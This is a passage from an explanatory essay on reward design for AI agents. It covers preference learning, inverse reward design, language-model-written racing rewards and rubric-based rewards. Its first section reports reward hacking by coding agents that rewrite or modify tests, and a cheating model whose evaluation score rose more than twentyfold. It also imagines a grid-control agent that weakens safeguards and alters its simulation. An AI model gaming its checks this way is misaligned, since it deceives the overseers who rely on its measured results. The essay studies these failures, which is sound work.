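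A tie like this doesn't by itself bias a model toward the shortcut. But training can settle on whichever option is easier to find, as it did in Çağatan and Zhao's version of the boat race. A shortcut that works on tasks the model can't yet solve has another advantage because it earns a reward where an honest attempt would earn nothing.

Coding agents pose a more direct risk because they can often change existing files. Wang and colleagues place rewriting the tests in their most serious category, where a model interferes with how its work is checked. Marklund and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, for reports that agents have modified tests to improve their results. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. If its reward depends on few outages and passing simulated safety checks, it could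 weaken the grid's protections and alter the simulation, which would improve both measures but make a major blackout more likely.

Shortcuts also make it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes instead of failures can only raise the estimate, so cheating appears to account for the more than twentyfold difference.

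The larger number shows how misleading a test score can be when nobody checks how the model got it. The smaller number is still more than a normal working day. Wang and colleagues likewise say that training on checkable answers has succeeded in practice, despite its faults. Models trained on imperfect proxies have learned a great deal of real programming, but they sometimes pass tests without doing the work.

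## Can the objective be learned instead of written?

When Clark and Amodei described the boat in the lagoon for OpenAI in 2016, they suggested three ways to give an agent a better goal without writing a better formula. The agent could copy people playing the game, learn from people's ratings of its play, or train on many similar games to infer what such games usually require, which is a form of *transfer learning*.

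Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race, so a program trained to copy players might have done the same instead of driving the boat in circles in the lagoon. Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of human feedback might also have prevented the circling. An agent that knew other racing games might have inferred that finishing mattered in this one, regardless of how the game awarded points.

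Their doubts were mostly about transfer. An agent trained on games where driving off the road has little penalty might wrongly learn that it is also harmless where the consequences are worse. A neural network that has learned a reward may also give high values to odd situations that match no real goal. Because training pushes an agent towards high reward, the agent may well end up in those situations.

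A simpler limit on copying people is the skill of the person copied. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used recordings of an expert game tester who averaged −8 at Pong. A negative score means losing, so a perfect copy of that player would also lose on average. Some tasks are hard to demonstrate at all, such as moving a robot whose body is nothing like a person's. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward from demonstrations and trains an agent on that reward.

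### Learning a reward from choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or define it. A person could in theory grade every step, but the agent may need thousands of hours of experience. So they trained a second neural network, the *reward model*, to predict what people would prefer. Three processes run side by side:

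- The agent acts, and training changes its policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
- A program picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
- Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices collected so far.

To connect rewards with choices, let A be the total predicted reward in the first clip and B the total in the second. The model's predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

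e^A / (e^A + e^B)

If A is 2 and B is 1, the model gives a 73 percent probability that the person picks the first clip. The training error for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The error is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case training lowers A and raises B. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which limits the effect of a mistaken choice.

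Choices between clips don't fully determine the reward. If the clips are the same length, adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so the predicted choices stay the same. In the invented boat race, such a constant could change the best policy, because a boat that lost 1 point every second did best by crashing early. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks, although they did so because an ending would itself give the agent information about the goal.

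On simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human choices did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, which took 5,500 choices, the results were more mixed. The raters saw less than 1 percent of the agent's experience and usually answered in three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 choices in under an hour, without writing a reward function for a backflip.

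The Atari game Enduro is a car race in which the player has to pass other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely passes any, so the algorithm learned little from the game's score. Human raters tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices did better than the one trained on the score. Another agent learned to stay level with the other cars from about 1,300 choices made under different instructions.

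If the objective is learned from people's choices, nobody has to turn the goal into a formula, but somebody still has to explain it to the raters. The Enduro instructions were to pass as many cars as possible and avoid being passed. Raters also had to judge only what they could see in the clip, and a two-second clip can't show who wins a race. In the invented race, where a circuit of the lagoon takes 15 seconds, a short clip from the lagoon would show a boat neatly hitting a target. A rater might well prefer it to a clip of a boat on an empty stretch of the course.

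### Waiting at the top of the ladder

Ibarz and colleagues combined the two kinds of human input. Their agents first imitated the expert's recordings, then trained on a reward model fitted to choices between clips. This method did better than imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games and reached superhuman scores in two, Pong and Enduro. In most experiments, a program replaced the human rater and always preferred the clip with more game points. Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could check how well the learned one matched it.

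They then took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes what happened in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to get past a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding but didn't jump up to catch him.

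Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only when they stopped collecting choices. If feedback continues during training, the rater soon sees clips of the agent stuck on the ladder and prefers almost anything else, which changes the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had also found that feedback needed to continue in Pong. When they collected all the choices at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but didn't learn to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

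With continuing feedback, a rater watches the agent and corrects its reward without having to write the correction. Someone still has to be there when the agent finds a new loophole. Ibarz and colleagues collected human choices about every six hours, which is safe in a video game, but a physical robot could do damage in that time.

Real raters also had aims that differed from the game's. Montezuma's Revenge doesn't subtract points for dying, but a rater marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the rater cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was supposed to help, but it trapped agents in repetitive movements that made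 no progress.

Another weakness is that a choice between two clips doesn't show how much better the preferred one is. A rater who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 points to 10. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if other pairs of clips happen to link the amounts. In the submarine game Seaquest, the choices failed to capture how much more it was worth to collect divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies. The agents trained on these choices never learned to surface, and they scored about 500. An agent trained on the game's own points scored 12,400, although it received far more information about its reward. In a boat race, choices between short clips may similarly fail to show how many collisions a win is worth.

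### Why the ladder earned reward

Marklund and colleagues explain the ladder by distinguishing reward from *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from its current situation onwards. Reaching the top of the ladder earns no reward in the game, but being there has high value because the key is close. A person comparing two clips may therefore prefer the one that ends there. The reward model is trained as if people judged only what happens within each clip, so it can fit this preference only by assigning a reward to standing on the top rung. An agent trained on this reward can then collect it at every step it stays there.

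They prove a very strong form of this. Suppose each clip shows a single move, both clips in a pair start from the same situation, and people also consider the value of the situation the move leads to. If enough choices link all the situations, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

A small example shows why this can be so harmful. An agent waits in a situation where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. From there it can move to the goal, which earns 20, and then it must return to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. The agent could also stay on the stepping stone and earn −1 at every step, the worst possible result.

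Now suppose the learned reward is right except that it gives 1 for the stepping stone, a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going to the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | −1 | 1 |

The small error reverses the ranking because the agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem wherever both conditions hold. They imagine an AI therapist for patients with compulsions, trained on a learned reward. Treatment begins by asking patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute. If the learned reward counts each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist can get more reward by repeating the first exercise than by curing patients.

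Raters' foresight probably isn't the whole explanation for the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen reward model from the best of several runs, and only the experiments with a program as the rater had several runs, so the models were probably trained on the program's ratings. The program counted the points within each clip and had no foresight. The reward model could still have learned to reward the ladder, because a clip that includes picking up the key also includes the moments just before it, and the rating doesn't show which moment earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues mention that badly timed rewards made some games exploitable. Christiano and colleagues noticed that the same effect could be useful. Their learned rewards credited behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which sometimes made them easier to learn from than the true reward.

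Whatever the cause, a learned reward can include some value, which helps the agent in some games and badly hurts it in others. Potential-based shaping, the safe form, would give the agent credit for reaching the top rung, take it away when the agent left, and give nothing for standing still. Marklund and colleagues cite earlier work on a similar idea, which rewards each action according to how it compares with the best one available. In theory this keeps the best policy unchanged, but agents did poorly when the learned version was only approximately right.

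### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach keeps the written reward but doesn't take it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but weak evidence of what the designer wants in others.

Suppose the designer of the boat race had pictured a course without the lagoon and chosen points as the reward. On that course, a boat that maximises points also finishes the race. The designer's choice would therefore make sense if the real goal was points, and equally if it was finishing. Once the lagoon opens, the two possible goals disagree. If the agent scores each policy under both, scaled so that a normal finish counts as 1, it gets:

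| Policy | If the goal is points | If the goal is finishing | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish and hit every target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that picks the policy with the best worst case finishes the race, even though the written reward mentions only points.

To make this precise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. For a given true goal, the chance that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

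e^(β × G)

Here G is how well an agent following the written reward would do on the true goal in the designer's environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal, given the reward the designer wrote.

The main experiment used a grid called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and targets, but the test maps were also 5 percent lava, which the written reward ignored. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that agreed on the designer's map, but lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other. In two harder versions, the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell.

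Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often the robot entered lava. In the first two versions, the robot that reasoned about the designer's goal reliably avoided it, while one that took the reward literally often didn't. The method worked about as well when the reward depended directly on the 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The other did worse because the reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers, which made the designer's possible goals harder to infer. The experimenters chose the rewards themselves or drew them at random, and no human designers took part.

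With this method, the designer doesn't have to foresee lava or a lagoon. But the agent needs a list of possible goals that includes something close to the right one. If finishing the race isn't on the list, the agent can't infer it. The agent also has to know which situations the designer had in mind. The lagoon was already in CoastRunners when OpenAI's researchers chose the score as the reward, so somebody would have had to tell the program that the researchers hadn't considered the lagoon.

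Assuming the worst also makes an agent avoid anything new, even if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They suggest it could ask the designer questions instead.

### Choosing weights by asking questions

Shi and Knox build a design method around such questions. The designer first asks why each item matters, and keeps asking until the answer is something wanted for its own sake. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because it saves time, and avoiding tolls matters because it saves money. The designer then chooses a measure for each goal, such as the trip's length in seconds or its cost in dollars.

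The second step shortens the list. The designer draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others and gives each measurement a cost, such as the cost of the equipment it needs. A measurement can be left out of the reward if the reward already covers everything that directly causes it. A standard algorithm then finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers the whole list.

This saves effort but can weaken the reward. Speed and distance determine how long a trip takes, so the method would let a designer replace time with those two. But time is distance divided by speed, and no weighted sum of speed and distance ranks all trips in the same order as time does. Unless the designer notices this and combines them differently, the reward could favour high average speed over short journey times, as did one of the faulty traffic proxies that Pan and colleagues tested.

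The third step sets the weights. The designer answers questions about invented outcomes instead of watching clips, and each answer rules out some of the remaining weights. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and the penalty for a collision is between 0 and 100. A program offers the designer a choice between a win with two collisions and a loss with none. If the designer prefers the win, the penalty must be below 50. If the designer would then rather lose than win with four collisions, it must be above 25. Each question halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to less than one point. A reward with more terms requires more questions, but the number should stay far below the thousands of choices that Christiano and colleagues needed.

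Questions about invented outcomes also deal with the problem of size in Seaquest, because the program can specify exact amounts. The designer doesn't need to know what any policy can achieve, as they did to calculate a safe collision penalty.

But the method depends on correct answers. The program never asks about anything that earlier answers have settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that the program can't detect a mistake. If the designer wrongly answers the first question in favour of the loss, every later question will concern penalties between 50 and 100, and the final weight will be too high no matter how carefully the designer answers the rest.

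Shi and Knox haven't tested the method on a trained agent. Their paper contains proofs and driving examples, but no experiments or answers from real people. The proofs concern the second step, finding the least burdensome set of measurements. The estimate of how many questions the third step needs comes from earlier work on the search methods it uses. Neither shows whether people can answer such questions reliably or whether an agent trained on the result would drive well.

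### A language model as reward designer

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Sherstan and colleagues tried to replace the years of work behind GT Sophy's reward with a one-line description of the task: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They kept it vague so that it wouldn't suggest how to write the reward.

The system works in rounds:

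- GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes ten reward functions as computer code. Each is a weighted sum, and the model picks the terms and the weights.
- A filter compares these rewards with judgements from earlier rounds and keeps the five that agree best.
- A learning algorithm trains one agent on each of the five.
- A second model, GPT-4.1, compares the agents in pairs, using driving data and video of up to three minutes, and the system ranks them.
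- A person watches the best agent and comments in writing. GPT-4o receives the comments along with that agent's reward and training record, and writes ten new rewards.

After four rounds, the system trains a final agent for five times as long on the best reward. GPT-4o works from a list of the information available about each car and the track, without access to the game's code. The filter probably contributed little, because in a separate check it needed about 100 earlier judgements to do clearly better than guessing, and each run collected at most 40.

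Ma and colleagues then faced the usual problem of measuring sportsmanship, which human experts judge for commercial versions of GT Sophy. They instead measured how long an agent spent touching other cars and how long it spent off course. They trained five GT Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among the five. They counted any new agent over either limit as finishing last. The others received their actual place in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers, starting from the back.

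Both numbers are proxies. Contact time is the same for the car that rams and the car that gets rammed, and neither number measures blocking without contact. Off-course time was needed because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. The limits also favour GT Sophy, which meets them by definition.

| Method | Runs within both limits | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards a round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
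| One reward a round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards a round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments made the clearest difference. Without them, most runs ended with an agent that spent too long in contact with other cars or off the track. The difference between three runs beating GT Sophy and one is too small to be strong evidence. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, and an expert's remarks may have added a lot of information to the one-line task description. All the races used the same car and track.

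To check GPT-4.1's judgement, ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents without knowing which was which. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74 percent of the time, close to the 79 percent rate at which they agreed with each other. Guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. But GPT-4.1 relied heavily on the driving data, and its agreement fell to 63 percent when it had only video, as the people did. Even people who knew the game disagreed on about one pair in five, which shows how much the one-line task leaves open to interpretation.

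All 200 rewards the researchers examined included progress along the track, a term to discourage collisions and a penalty for leaving the course. Just over half rewarded staying near the centre line, which is a way of driving rather than a goal of racing. Only 15.5 percent gave a bonus for finishing. GT Sophy's reward had been public since 2022, so GPT-4o may have learned some of these terms from it.

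The weights still had to be chosen carefully. Ma and colleagues took a reward that had produced a poor agent and adjusted its weights until it correlated almost perfectly with their best reward. In one of two such tests, the retrained agent finished higher but collided more.

The same system also produced an agent that raced in reverse and another that drifted as much as possible, each from a single sentence and a single run. It makes writing code much less of an obstacle, but each run trains twenty agents before the final one, and the designer still has to recognise and describe bad driving.

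### Checklists for language models

Developers who train language models have turned to a related method for work that no program can grade. A unit test can check code and an answer key can check arithmetic, but neither can be used to judge whether medical advice is good. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that training on checkable answers requires a correct answer to check against.

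A *rubric* breaks quality down into separate criteria, like a teacher's marking scheme. The criteria for medical advice might include naming the likely cause, warning about a dangerous drug combination and saying when to see a doctor. A grader, usually another language model, checks which criteria the answer meets, and the marks add up to a reward.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such checklists directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. It reports that the trained models consistently did better than strong baselines on both rubric-graded and multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice result is more convincing, because a model could raise its rubric scores by learning what graders like, but that wouldn't help it pick the right option from a list.

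Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes experiments in which rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would not have penalised. In another, researchers used answer keys for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either alone.

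In the boat race, a rubric would spare the designer from writing a program that detects ramming. The rubric could include a line on whether the boat rammed anyone, which a model could judge by watching the race. This replaces the labelling function, which was the hardest part of a reward machine to write. But the designer then depends on how well the model can recognize what happens in the race, and GPT-4.1 did much worse at judging races when it had only video.

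A rubric's marks still form a weighted sum, so the weights need to be good. Suppose a rubric for medical advice gives 5 marks for the right diagnosis and 1 mark each for six smaller points, such as a polite tone and clear headings. An answer with the wrong diagnosis that meets all six smaller points scores 6, while one that gets only the diagnosis right scores 5.
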